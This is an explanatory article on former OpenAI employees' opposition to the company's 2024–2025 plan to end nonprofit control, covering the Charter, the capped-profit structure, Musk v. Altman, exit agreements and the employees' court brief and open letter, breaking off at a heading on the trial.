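# Former OpenAI employees' opposition to the company's for-profit conversion

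## How was OpenAI governed, and what did it plan to change?

OpenAI, the American artificial intelligence company that makes ChatGPT, began as a charity in 2015. From 2019 the charity controlled a for-profit subsidiary that employed most of the staff. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to move control of the business from the charity to a for-profit company. Former employees opposed the plan in April 2025, in a brief they offered to a federal court and in an open letter to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the charity would keep control, and in October 2025 it restructured on terms the two attorneys general had required. The dispute was about rules OpenAI had written for itself in its early years, and how far charity law would enforce them.

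### The charity and its Charter

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk launched OpenAI as a research laboratory in December 2015. Google already owned DeepMind, then the leading laboratory in the field. Not for Private Gain (2025), the open letter to the attorneys general, attributes the founders' choice of a charity to their worry that a company answerable to shareholders would be the first to build a very powerful technology. They set it up as OpenAI, Inc., a Delaware nonprofit corporation with its main office in San Francisco (hereafter the nonprofit). The nonprofit relied on donations, which OpenAI (2024) put at $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Musk, plus free or discounted computing from Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

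OpenAI is a charity with a legal purpose, and the wording of that purpose changed. According to a court filing by the company's lawyers (OpenAI, 2025), the founding certificate described it as funding research, development and distribution of AI technology that would benefit the public. Everybody in the dispute argued about the later wording, which gives the mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. As worded, building the technology is one way to pursue that mission, not the purpose itself.

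OpenAI's Charter is the fullest early statement of how it meant to pursue the mission. OpenAI first published it in April 2018, according to Willison (2026), a software developer who has tracked the wording of OpenAI's website. In the Charter, OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It said that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and that it would consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else reach the goal.

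The Charter's most unusual promise follows from that last point. OpenAI feared that the final stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions, so it promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. The commitment is fairly loose, because OpenAI would decide whether a rival qualified and would work out the terms of any help case by case. Still, no ordinary company could easily make such a promise, because keeping it could wipe out the shareholders' investment. Altman (2026) left the commitment out of a new list of OpenAI's guiding principles, *Our principles*, as Euronews (2026) pointed out, although the Charter is still on OpenAI's website.

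### The capped-profit company

Donations did not cover the cost of computing. By 2019 OpenAI's leaders estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion, and they looked for a way to raise money from investors without adopting their priorities. On 11 March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, which it called a "capped-profit" company. It was a limited partnership in which the nonprofit, as general partner, ran the business, while investors and employees, as limited partners, shared in the profits. All investors and employees signed agreements that the company's obligation to the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake as a result.

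OpenAI capped each investor's total return at a multiple of their investment, agreed in advance. The multiple was 100 for the first round, and OpenAI expected to set it lower in later rounds. A first-round investor who put in $10 million could therefore receive at most $1 billion. If that stake would have earned $3 billion without a cap, the other $2 billion would go to the nonprofit. First-round investors put in a little over $100 million in total, so together they could receive somewhat more than $10 billion before any excess from their investments went to the nonprofit.

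In effect, the nonprofit would be paid only after investors and staff, but there was no limit on what it could receive. It would get nothing from a modest success but nearly everything from a success on the scale OpenAI had in mind, since OpenAI expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff.

OpenAI also wrote rules for the nonprofit's board, which controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions, such as payouts, where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. In March 2019, three of the eight directors (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) worked for the company.

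Microsoft invested $1 billion later that year. The terms reflected the same caution by excluding whatever came after AGI. In the July 2019 announcement that Willison quotes, OpenAI spoke of licensing "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft.

Altman presented this structure to Congress as a reason to trust the company. Altman, in *Testimony of Sam Altman before the US Senate*, told senators in May 2023 that it kept OpenAI focused on its long-term mission. His description contained five safeguards:

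1. The nonprofit, a public charity, fully controls the for-profit business.
2. Each director must act to further the mission, and the nonprofit's principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI's investors.
3. Independent directors, who own no equity in OpenAI, hold the majority on the board.
4. Binding legal commitments cap the profits of investors and employees, and the nonprofit keeps all the remaining value.
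5. The nonprofit governs AGI technologies.

The duty to the mission comes from charity law, so the board cannot vote it away. The profit caps and the reservation of AGI, however, rested on contracts, and the independent majority rested on OpenAI's own commitment. OpenAI could seek to renegotiate the contracts or revise the commitment, though the nonprofit's directors would still have had to show that a revision served the mission. Control made the other safeguards matter in practice because it let the board overrule or remove the people running the business. The board used this power when it briefly dismissed Altman in November 2023.

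### Who can hold a charity to its purpose

A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act for a beneficiary rather than for oneself. Directors of a business owe this duty mainly to the company and its shareholders, while directors of a charity owe it to the charitable purpose. Under OpenAI's 2019 structure, the nonprofit's directors had to ask whether releasing a model served the mission. They could hold back a model they believed to be dangerous, even if it would earn billions and even if the business never made a profit. The investors had accepted this in writing.

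Not for Private Gain goes further, arguing that under Delaware law an act that clearly threatens a charity's goals is outside the corporation's powers and does not bind the charity, even if directors with no personal interest approved it.

Shareholders can sue directors who they think have betrayed them, but a charity has no shareholders. American states therefore rely on the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, to enforce a charity's duties on behalf of the public, its beneficiary. Kathleen Jennings of Delaware had authority over OpenAI because the nonprofit was incorporated there, and Rob Bonta of California had it because the nonprofit kept its charitable assets in his state. Either could investigate a restructuring or go to court to stop it, so OpenAI could not safely restructure over their objection.

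A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with shareholders, and its founding document states a public benefit that it will pursue alongside profit. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of others whom the company affects, and the stated benefit. The form is not unusual, and Musk set up his own AI company, xAI, as a PBC in 2023.

The directors of a PBC could also decide to hold back the dangerous model in the example. The law would let them give safety great weight, but it would require them to weigh the shareholders' loss too. The change would also affect who could enforce the directors' duties. According to the open letter's signatories, the public and the officials who act for it cannot sue a PBC's directors for neglecting the public benefit, while shareholders can sue over how the directors balance the competing interests. The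 signatories expected shareholders to use that power to push for higher returns. Most shareholders probably would, although under OpenAI's plan the nonprofit itself was going to be one of the large shareholders.

### The plan of 27 December 2024

On December 27, 2024, OpenAI published the restructuring plan its board was considering. The capped-profit company would become a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares and adopt OpenAI's mission as its stated public benefit. The nonprofit would exchange its existing interest for shares in the PBC, at a value that independent financial advisers would determine. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hire its own leadership and staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

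OpenAI argued that it again needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors at this scale wanted conventional equity and a more standard structure. It also said the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those who financed the mission, and made it hard for the nonprofit to do more than control the business. The open letter's signatories replied that OpenAI had not explained how any of this advanced the charitable purpose.

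The plan removed the first of Altman's five safeguards, because the nonprofit would own part of the business but no longer run it. The nonprofit's directors would still have a duty to put the mission first, but they would be overseeing grants and programs, while the people deciding what to build and release would have the PBC's duty to balance competing interests. OpenAI described the profit caps as part of the existing structure but did not specify whether the PBC would keep them. The terms "ordinary shares" and "conventional equity" are hard to reconcile with a cap on returns, and Fortune (2024) reported the same day that the limits on investors' returns and the special treatment of AGI were likely to change. OpenAI also did not specify whether the PBC would have a majority of independent directors, who would govern AGI, or whether the stop-and-assist commitment would survive.

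Exchanging the nonprofit's last-in-line claim for ordinary shares was a large financial change in itself. As a hypothetical example, suppose the caps for all investors and employees total $100 billion and the nonprofit trades its claim for a quarter of the shares.

| Total the business pays out over its life | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with a quarter of the shares |
|---|---|---|
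| $80 billion | $0 | $20 billion |
| $133 billion | $33 billion | $33 billion |
| $1 trillion | $900 billion | $250 billion |

Shares would be better for the nonprofit than its existing claim on profits if OpenAI became an ordinary large company, but much worse if AGI brought the kind of returns that led OpenAI to create the caps. A fair price for the exchange depended on how likely those returns were, and OpenAI's leaders had said for years that they were likely. A valuation would also have to put a figure on control of OpenAI, which has no obvious market price when the seller is a charity that holds it for humanity's benefit.

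OpenAI objected to the word "conversion". In an April 2025 court filing, it called the claim that the nonprofit would convert into a for-profit enterprise false, because the nonprofit would continue to exist and would be among the best-resourced in history. "We never planned to have the nonprofit convert into anything," Altman told a Senate committee in May 2025, according to the transcript published by Senator Blunt Rochester's office. He was right about the legal entity. The for-profit subsidiary would change form, and the nonprofit would continue beside it with more money but less power. The former employees objected to the nonprofit losing control of the business, whether or not it continued to exist, and "for-profit conversion" is the common shorthand for that loss of control. In its *November update*, Not for Private Gain described the original proposal as a typical PBC next to an entirely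 separate philanthropic body, with no explicit connection to AI safety or security.

### Musk v. Altman

Before OpenAI published its plan, Musk had asked a federal court to stop it. He had left OpenAI's board in February 2018. OpenAI says he left after his co-founders refused to give him majority ownership and control of a for-profit arm, which he and they all favored at the time, and rejected his proposal to merge OpenAI into Tesla. He started xAI, a direct competitor, in March 2023.

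Musk filed his complaint against defendants including Altman, Brockman and OpenAI on 5 August 2024 in the Northern District of California. An amended version in November added xAI and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, as plaintiffs and Microsoft as a defendant. Only one of its 26 claims clearly bears on the nonprofit's control. In it, Musk argued that he had given money on the promise that OpenAI would use it for charity, that gifts on those terms created a charitable trust (property that the holder must use for the stated charitable purpose), and that turning the enterprise toward profit broke the trust. The complaint also listed Bonta, California's attorney general, as a defendant because he had not responded to the plaintiffs' efforts to bring him in on their side.

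Because a trial was a long way off, Musk and Zilis (2024), together with xAI, asked the court in *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* to bar OpenAI from furthering the conversion or transferring material assets until then. They also asked it to forbid alleged deals that kept investors away from rivals, overlaps between the boards of OpenAI and Microsoft, and business with firms in which a defendant had a material financial interest. A preliminary injunction is hard to get because the plaintiff must normally show that it is likely to win at trial, that it would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and that the balance of hardship and the public interest favor the order.

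Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California denied the plaintiffs a preliminary injunction on 4 March 2025. In her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), she sharply criticised the claim that OpenAI had told investors not to fund competitors, for which the plaintiffs' original motion had offered three newspaper articles and no statement from any investor. She was much more cautious about the charitable trust claim. Whether Musk's gifts had created a trust "remains a toss-up", she wrote, as quoted in Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, so the plaintiffs had not shown that they were likely to succeed on that claim. She also saw evidence that Musk had once considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company. But she added that if a trust did exist and OpenAI was breaching it, the balance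 of hardship would favour the plaintiffs.

OpenAI defeated Musk's request for an injunction, but the judge left the underlying dispute open. Joseph Grundfest, a law professor at Stanford, took her to mean that there might well be a charitable trust and a serious flaw in the plan, but that she needed more evidence, as quoted in NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025). Her scheduling fits that reading. She had not expected the whole case to be ready for trial until 2027 or 2028, but she offered to hear the trust claim in the fall of 2025 because of the public interest at stake. At a hearing on 4 April 2025, she set the trial for 16 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk-Altman Fight Over OpenAI Overhaul Set for March Trial* (2025). In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its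 nonprofit origins, Fortune (2026) reported.

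## Who were the former employees, and what did they stand to gain or lose?

On 11 April 2025 Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, asked Gonzalez Rogers, the judge in Musk's lawsuit, to accept an amicus brief setting out the objections of twelve former employees. An amicus brief is a filing by someone who is not a party to a case but offers to help the court. Twelve days later the Not for Private Gain group published its open letter to the attorneys general, signed by ten former employees as well as academics and nonprofit organizations. Five of the ten had also signed the brief, so seventeen former employees signed at least one of the two documents.

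### The seventeen

| Signed | Former employees |
|---|---|
| Both documents | Steven Adler (2020–2024), Jacob Hilton (2018–2023), Daniel Kokotajlo (2022–2024), Gretchen Krueger (2019–2024), Girish Sastry (2019–2024) |
| The court brief only | Rosemary Campbell, Neil Chowdhury, Todor Markov, Richard Ngo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright, Jeffrey Wu |
| The open letter only | Page Hedley (2017–2018), Scott Aaronson (2022–2024), Ryan Lowe (2019–2024), Nisan Stiennon (2018–2020), Anish Tondwalkar (2023–2024) |

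The years come from the letter, where Not for Private Gain printed them beside the names. The twelve former employees on the brief worked at OpenAI at various times between 2018 and 2024, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*.

Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, counted nine former employees among the signatories on the day the letter came out, but the letter's page now lists ten. Her count leaves out Hedley. His name is at the top of the list, next to staff of advocacy groups and far from the other former employees, so she may have overlooked him.

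Most of the twelve had job titles in AI safety, policy, or alignment research, according to Goldman (2025) in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*. Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Kokotajlo had joined as a governance researcher, and Krueger had been a policy researcher. Saunders had worked on the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in 2023 to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Markov had been a researcher at OpenAI and was one at Anthropic, a rival AI company, when he signed.

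Seven of the ten former employees who signed the letter left OpenAI in 2024. In May of that year, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, to which it had promised 20% of its computing power over four years. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned that month and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", NBC Los Angeles reported. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) gives Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of the staff who had once focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left by August. Kokotajlo was not a neutral source, but the departures of both Superalignment leaders lend his estimate some support.

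All seventeen had left OpenAI by the end of 2024. They could describe how the company had recruited them and what its leaders had promised staff, but they had no firsthand knowledge of what the board discussed in 2025.

### What it cost to criticize OpenAI

Until May 2024, departing employees who wanted to criticize OpenAI in public risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI paid its staff partly in holding-company units that vested, or became the employee's own, over time. It told departing employees in their exit papers to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units (OpenAI, 2024).

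Employees who signed the agreement gave up nearly all legal claims against the company, including claims about retaliation and whistleblowing. They also promised not to make derogatory statements to any third party in a way calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. The promise had no end date and also covered statements about OpenAI's officers and directors. Employees could discuss the agreement only with their lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family. If OpenAI established a breach, it could take back the units and recover its legal fees.

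In return for the signature, OpenAI offered only to let the employee keep units that had already vested. An employment lawyer quoted by Business Insider called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

OpenAI's release still allowed a signatory to give information to a state or federal agency, so its wording probably protected a private complaint to an attorney general. Publishing the same complaint as an open letter was much riskier, as was a public court filing like Markov's, in which he accused Altman of lying to employees.

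Kokotajlo refused to sign when he resigned in the spring of 2024. TIME puts the equity he stood to lose at about $2 million, and he thought it was at least 85% of his family's net worth. He was still not entirely free to talk, because he remained bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

The terms became public in mid-May 2024, when Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that they barred former employees from criticizing OpenAI for life. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her as writing that even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it. Altman replied within days that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

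Piper then published documents that made this harder to believe. Business Insider reported that Altman had signed the holding company's incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, which gave the company sweeping powers over equity. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* concluded that the documents "suggest Altman did know". His signature shows that he approved the arrangement, but it doesn't prove that he understood it, since a chief executive can sign long papers without reading every clause. Markov later told the court that the episode had destroyed his trust in Altman.

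OpenAI backed down on 23 May 2024, writing in a memo to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It also said it would not enforce the clauses against disparaging the company or soliciting its staff, and would remove non-disparagement from its standard exit papers. The exception was mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to disparage the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) therefore described a "majority" of past employees as free, not all of them. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, whose name is on the exit letter as general counsel, apologized for the distress it had caused.

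Because of the concession, anyone whom OpenAI had released could sign a hostile brief in April 2025 without risking their vested units under the old clause. They still had to protect OpenAI's confidential information, and some must have worried about what a powerful former employer could do to their careers. But signing in 2025 took much less courage than Kokotajlo's refusal a year earlier, even though he kept his units after all if OpenAI kept its promise.

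### The right-to-warn letter

Some of the seventeen had already gone public together. On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI's concession, the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) asked all the leading AI companies to stop punishing staff who spoke up about risks. Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders and Wainwright signed both this letter and the court brief the following April.

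The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, whereas governments did not yet regulate many of the dangers that worried them. They asked companies for four commitments:

- to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and not to retaliate by touching vested benefits;
- to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
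- to let staff raise concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against someone who discloses confidential information about risks after the other channels have failed.

Critics said the letter lacked detail. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo had made only one specific complaint in the press coverage, which was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Platformer also suggested that the signatories' agreements may still have stopped them from saying more. That is a fair excuse, but outsiders still had little they could check.

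The April 2025 documents were much easier to assess. In them, the former employees objected to a single transaction that OpenAI had itself announced, and they could quote the company's published promises against it. All of the former employees signed by name, whereas six of the thirteen signers in 2024 had stayed anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

In 2024 Kokotajlo and his co-signatories wrote that they did not believe "bespoke structures of corporate governance" were enough to overcome the companies' financial incentives. Ten months later four of them went to court to defend OpenAI's bespoke structure. The two positions are in some tension but compatible, since a safeguard can be too weak to rely on and still be worth keeping. These four, at least, were not defending nonprofit control out of a belief that it had worked well.

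### Equity and rival employers

OpenAI responded to both documents by pointing out where some of its critics worked. It told Goldman that the planned public benefit corporation would have the same structure as Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work". The remark implied that these critics were helping a competitor and that they had accepted a corporate structure there that they opposed at OpenAI.

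Markov did work at Anthropic. OpenAI did not name anyone else, and after Goldman published her article on the open letter, the group behind the letter said that none of the former OpenAI employees who signed it worked at Anthropic. If that is correct, the five people who signed both documents did not work there, and any other Anthropic employees would have to be among Campbell, Chowdhury, Ngo, Saunders, Wainwright and Wu.

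Anthropic did have something to gain from a court order blocking OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI had just agreed to a $40 billion funding round at a $300 billion valuation, NBC San Diego reported, and had to finish restructuring by the end of 2025 to receive the full amount. An order could have cost OpenAI a lot of money, leaving it less to spend on computing power as it competed with Anthropic. The criticism about corporate form is weaker. The letter's signatories argued that OpenAI had promised more than an ordinary company does, had benefited from the promise, and should keep it. They did not claim that an ordinary company could never build AGI responsibly.

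The former employees' OpenAI equity gave them a financial reason not to oppose the conversion. If the new company dropped the caps on investors' and employees' returns, they could expect to share in profits that would otherwise have gone to the nonprofit. They would also benefit from the new investment that depended on the conversion.

Markov told Goldman that "a large fraction of my life's savings are in OpenAI equity" and that he would lose a lot of money if Musk won. Any Anthropic shares he held would have given him the opposite incentive, but Goldman does not report whether he had any. According to The Decoder, Markov also wrote on X that the filing had nothing to do with Musk "and everything to do with the public interest".

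Goldman doesn't list holdings for the other eleven on the brief. Several probably had some equity, since OpenAI routinely granted units to its staff. Hedley probably had none from his time there, because he left before the capped-profit company existed. Such equity could be a large part of someone's wealth and hard to turn into cash. A former researcher who signed neither document told Fortune (2026) in July that his locked-up OpenAI equity was a "huge proportion" of his net worth and that he was stressed about what would happen to it.

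On balance, money is a poor explanation for what the former employees did, and disappointment is a better one. Many of them had worked on safety at a company that, in their view, had stopped taking it seriously, and people who leave on those terms may be quick to assume bad faith. This possible bias matters most where a reader has to take someone's word, as with Markov's account of what Altman knew, and much less for the argument about nonprofit control, which relies mainly on documents that OpenAI published.

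### How much of the staff they represented

Seventeen people would be less than 1% of OpenAI's workforce, which the letter's signatories put at "thousands of employees". The comparison is rough, because none of the seventeen still worked there and people could agree without signing. Leike and Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy research, publicly criticized the restructuring but signed neither the brief nor the letter. Current employees had obvious reasons not to sign anything, and they stood to gain from the plan through their equity.

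After the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that the "vast majority" of employees were apparently willing to resign en masse if he did not return. The seventeen clearly did not speak for OpenAI's employees in general. But the staff who backed Altman were objecting to a sudden dismissal that the board had barely explained, and OpenAI did not publish its plan to end the nonprofit's control until more than a year later. At least six signers of the April letter were working at OpenAI when Altman was dismissed, and some of them may have backed him too.

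## What did twelve of them tell the court, and what came of the case?

In Lessig's brief, the twelve argued that if the nonprofit agreed to a change "which took away its controlling role" over the business, "that would fundamentally violate its mission", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight* (2025). They defended the capped-profit arrangement of 2019 and did not ask OpenAI to stop making money.

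### The argument for keeping control

The argument is roughly that the nonprofit exists to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, and OpenAI may well build it. Whoever runs OpenAI will decide how much safety work to do before a release, and whether to race a rival or help it. A nonprofit that controls the company can make those decisions itself, while one that only owns shares can vote for directors and give away money. If it gave up control, the nonprofit would lose its most direct way of doing its job, however much it received in exchange.

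OpenAI had promised that independent advisers would value the nonprofit's interest. If the twelve former employees were right, even a fair price would not have made the plan acceptable.

Their best example was the stop-and-assist commitment. If a careful rival were one year from AGI and OpenAI were two years away, the Charter would let the nonprofit's directors order the company to stop competing and lend the rival its researchers, even if OpenAI's investors lost everything. Directors of a PBC who gave the same order would wipe out the investments of its shareholders, the only people entitled to sue them. The twelve therefore argued, in a brief quoted by The Decoder, that a restructured OpenAI "can no longer credibly commit" to the promise. Its shareholders would want it to "race ahead to catch up, potentially cutting corners on safety to do so." The twelve also warned that the company might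 develop powerful AI "concentrated among its shareholders", according to Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit* (2025).

This is a good argument about incentives, but it makes the old structure look slightly better than it was. Nonprofit control allowed the board to keep the promise but did not make that likely, because a board that did not want to stop competing could simply find that no rival qualified for help.

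### What OpenAI had told its staff

Much of the brief described what OpenAI's leaders had told the people they hired. The twelve said executives repeatedly stressed the importance of the nonprofit's oversight during their time there, according to Reuters' *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* (2025). They said many colleagues had joined because of the nonprofit's mission. The Decoder reported that some recruits had turned down offers from Google and Anthropic because they believed a nonprofit would keep the work ethical.

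The brief's most specific evidence was an all-hands meeting around the end of 2020. According to the brief, as Firstpost reported it, Altman told staff that the nonprofit's governance and oversight were "critical" to making sure safety and broad benefits to society came before short-term financial gain.

Not all twelve could have heard Altman say it, since Kokotajlo, for one, joined in 2022, but Hilton, Krueger and Sastry worked at OpenAI throughout 2020. A recollection of a meeting more than four years earlier is not strong evidence by itself, but this one fits Altman's Senate testimony of May 2023, and there is little reason to doubt that he said something like it.

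Rose Chan Loui, who directs a center on philanthropy and nonprofits at UCLA's law school, came to a similar view from older emails released through Musk's lawsuit. She said in Obsolete's *Inside OpenAI's Controversial Plan to Abandon its Nonprofit* that they showed the founders' reasoning "really was driven by recruiting needs". If she is right, OpenAI had already gained the main benefit of being a nonprofit when it proposed to end the nonprofit's control, and would be in a poor position to call a promise it had used to hire scarce researchers a technicality.

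The value of this evidence to Musk in court is much less clear. NBC San Diego's *Ex-OpenAI staffers support Musk's case against startup's effort to transform into for-profit* quotes the brief as saying that the conversion would "breach the trust of employees, donors, and other stakeholders". That passage uses "trust" in the everyday sense, but Musk had to prove that his own gifts had created a charitable trust. What Altman told employees in 2020 is weak evidence of what the founders told a donor in 2015. Even the Charter is awkward evidence on this point. OpenAI published it in April 2018, two months after Musk left the board, so it can hardly have set the terms of money he had already given.

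### Markov's declaration

Markov added a three-page declaration (a signed statement of fact for the court) that was much angrier than the brief. He began with the exit agreements OpenAI had used to keep departing employees quiet. The episode convinced him that Altman "was a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the practice, according to Goldman. He concluded that Altman was probably lying to staff about other important matters, including whether OpenAI meant what it said in the Charter.

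He wrote that OpenAI had used the Charter as "a smoke screen, something to attract and retain idealistic talent", and that the document put no real check on the company's growth or its pursuit of AGI. The restructuring plan further convinced him that the Charter and the mission had been a facade all along.

The declaration's argument gets weaker with each step. Altman's signature on the holding company's papers gives the first step some support. Markov also had reason to stop taking Altman's word, since someone who misleads staff about one thing may well mislead them about another. But the last step, that OpenAI never took the Charter seriously, doesn't follow. OpenAI's leaders could have believed in the Charter in 2018 and found it inconvenient once the company was worth hundreds of billions of dollars. In 2019 they also put some of it into contracts that required investors to agree that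 the Charter came first, which people who want only a recruiting slogan don't usually do.

Markov's account seems to undercut the brief, but the two are probably compatible, because the nonprofit's legal power doesn't depend on its leaders' sincerity. A board with legal control can overrule a chief executive whether or not he believes in the mission, so a court could have reason to protect the nonprofit's structure even if the Charter was never a real check. Markov told Obsolete in a written statement that the fundamental question was whether the nonprofit would "maintain legal control over the for profit". On that view, distrust of Altman makes legal control more important.

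### OpenAI's reply

Goldman noted that OpenAI did not respond directly to the allegations about Altman. The company said in a short statement that the nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that the mission would stay the same, but neither assurance addressed the nonprofit's loss of control.

OpenAI had a more serious case than its statement suggests. Reuters reported that the company argued it could not raise enough money while the nonprofit was in control, and that the nonprofit's stake would grow in value with the company, giving it ample resources for its mission. Pressure from investors supported the first argument. The $40 billion round had conditions attached, and Obsolete reported that the $6.6 billion OpenAI had raised the previous October came with a deadline of October 2026, after which investors might be able to demand their money back with interest.

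In answer to the point about resources, a former employee whom Obsolete did not name compared OpenAI's nonprofit to one that had a controlling interest in the Manhattan Project in 1943 and a mission to ensure that nuclear technology benefits humanity. The former employee asked how much money that nonprofit should sell its interest for. Michael Dorff, who directs a business law institute at UCLA, agreed that no sum would put OpenAI's nonprofit in a better position to pursue its mission, since it already controlled the market leader.

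The analogy is persuasive as long as the project keeps its funding. The American government was not going to cut off the Manhattan Project because of who controlled it, but OpenAI said its investors might more or less cut it off for that reason. A nonprofit does not protect anyone from AGI by controlling a laboratory that has run out of money and stopped competing. The argument therefore depends on whether investors would really have refused to fund AI research at a company under nonprofit control. In May 2025, OpenAI weakened its claim that they might refuse by announcing that the nonprofit would keep control after all.

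### Taking Musk's side without taking Musk's part

News outlets reported that the twelve were backing Musk, and in the legal sense they were, because they filed in support of his arguments that the restructuring was unlawful. Markov had denied on X that the filing was about Musk, and The Decoder quoted him on its aim: "The nonprofit needs to retain control of the for-profit."

The distinction matters because Musk and the twelve shared only some of the same goals. In February 2025 a group led by Musk had offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, which Obsolete interpreted as a likely attempt either to derail the conversion or to raise its price. If the nonprofit had accepted, it would have lost control of OpenAI to Musk instead of to OpenAI's shareholders. Most of the twelve's argument counts against that outcome, and none of it supports it.

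OpenAI had a strong interest in linking the former employees to Musk, because people who saw them as another of his means of harming the company could dismiss their brief without reading it. According to NBC San Diego, OpenAI had countersued Musk that same week, alleging that he had "tried every tool available to harm" the company, and had asked for punitive damages and an order to stop him from interfering further.

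The twelve chose to file in Musk's lawsuit, which tied their public-interest argument to a plaintiff with an obvious commercial motive and to a legal claim about his donations that was not really theirs. The open letter to the attorneys general avoided both problems.

### Encode's brief and the judge's refusal

Before the twelve asked to be heard, a youth-led advocacy organization called Encode had offered the court a brief on 27 December 2024, the day OpenAI published its restructuring plan. Encode sided with Musk but kept some distance from him. Its *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) supported only "the part" of his motion that sought to stop the restructuring, and not his complaints about investors and overlapping boards. Encode also declared that no party's lawyers had written any of the brief and that nobody else had paid for it. Musk's side consented to the filing,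 but OpenAI and Microsoft did not.

Encode addressed whether the judge should grant a preliminary injunction. Because that decision depends partly on the public interest, Encode argued that the public had an interest in safe AI and that the restructuring would harm that interest. Some of its evidence was thin. For example, it cited an opinion poll in which 86% of voters believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event, but this doesn't show that nonprofit control would make them safer.

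Encode's legal argument was better. It relied on *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware case, for the rule that the people who control a charity have a special duty to advance its goals and protect its assets. It argued that the nonprofit's control of OpenAI was itself one of those assets, and that the nonprofit should not sell it at any price. Like the twelve, Encode cited the stop-and-assist commitment, but it asked how a for-profit company could *legally* stop competing and help a rival. That objection is probably too strong, because a PBC's directors may give great weight to their stated public benefit and could at least try to defend such a decision. The twelve's claim that no one could rely on the directors to make that decision is harder to answer.

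Encode had also found a safeguard that Altman left out of his list for the Senate. In a text message of October 2022, which OpenAI had published to embarrass Musk, Altman wrote that the capped-profit structure "lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety". That would let the nonprofit's board make every investor's stake worthless, a power that a company with ordinary shareholders could not plausibly give its board. The message is Altman's own private description of what the structure was for, though it is not a contract and Encode could not say how the board would have used the power.

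Gonzalez Rogers accepted Encode's brief. She refused the former employees' brief in a footnote to her early May 2025 order on the defendants' motions to dismiss parts of the case. She wrote that the proposed brief contained factual assertions and "does not assist the Court's understanding of the legal issues" she needed to resolve.

The timing explains most of the difference. On a motion to dismiss, the judge asks whether the plaintiff would have a legal case if everything in the complaint were true, so new facts from outsiders don't help, however accurate they are. On a preliminary injunction, the judge does consider evidence and the public interest, but she had already denied that motion on 4 March, more than five weeks before the twelve filed. Their brief might have been better received in January.

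The brief might also have failed then because of its content. Encode had no inside knowledge and offered a point of view, while the former employees gave an account of who had said what at OpenAI. Courts normally want such an account from witnesses who testify under oath and are cross-examined, which an amicus brief doesn't require. Where the twelve did argue about law and policy, they mostly agreed with Musk, whose own lawyers could make those arguments.

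The refusal was a setback for the former employees. Gonzalez Rogers found that she did not need their facts yet. She did not find those facts wrong, or rule on the employees' honesty or their view of the mission.

### The trial

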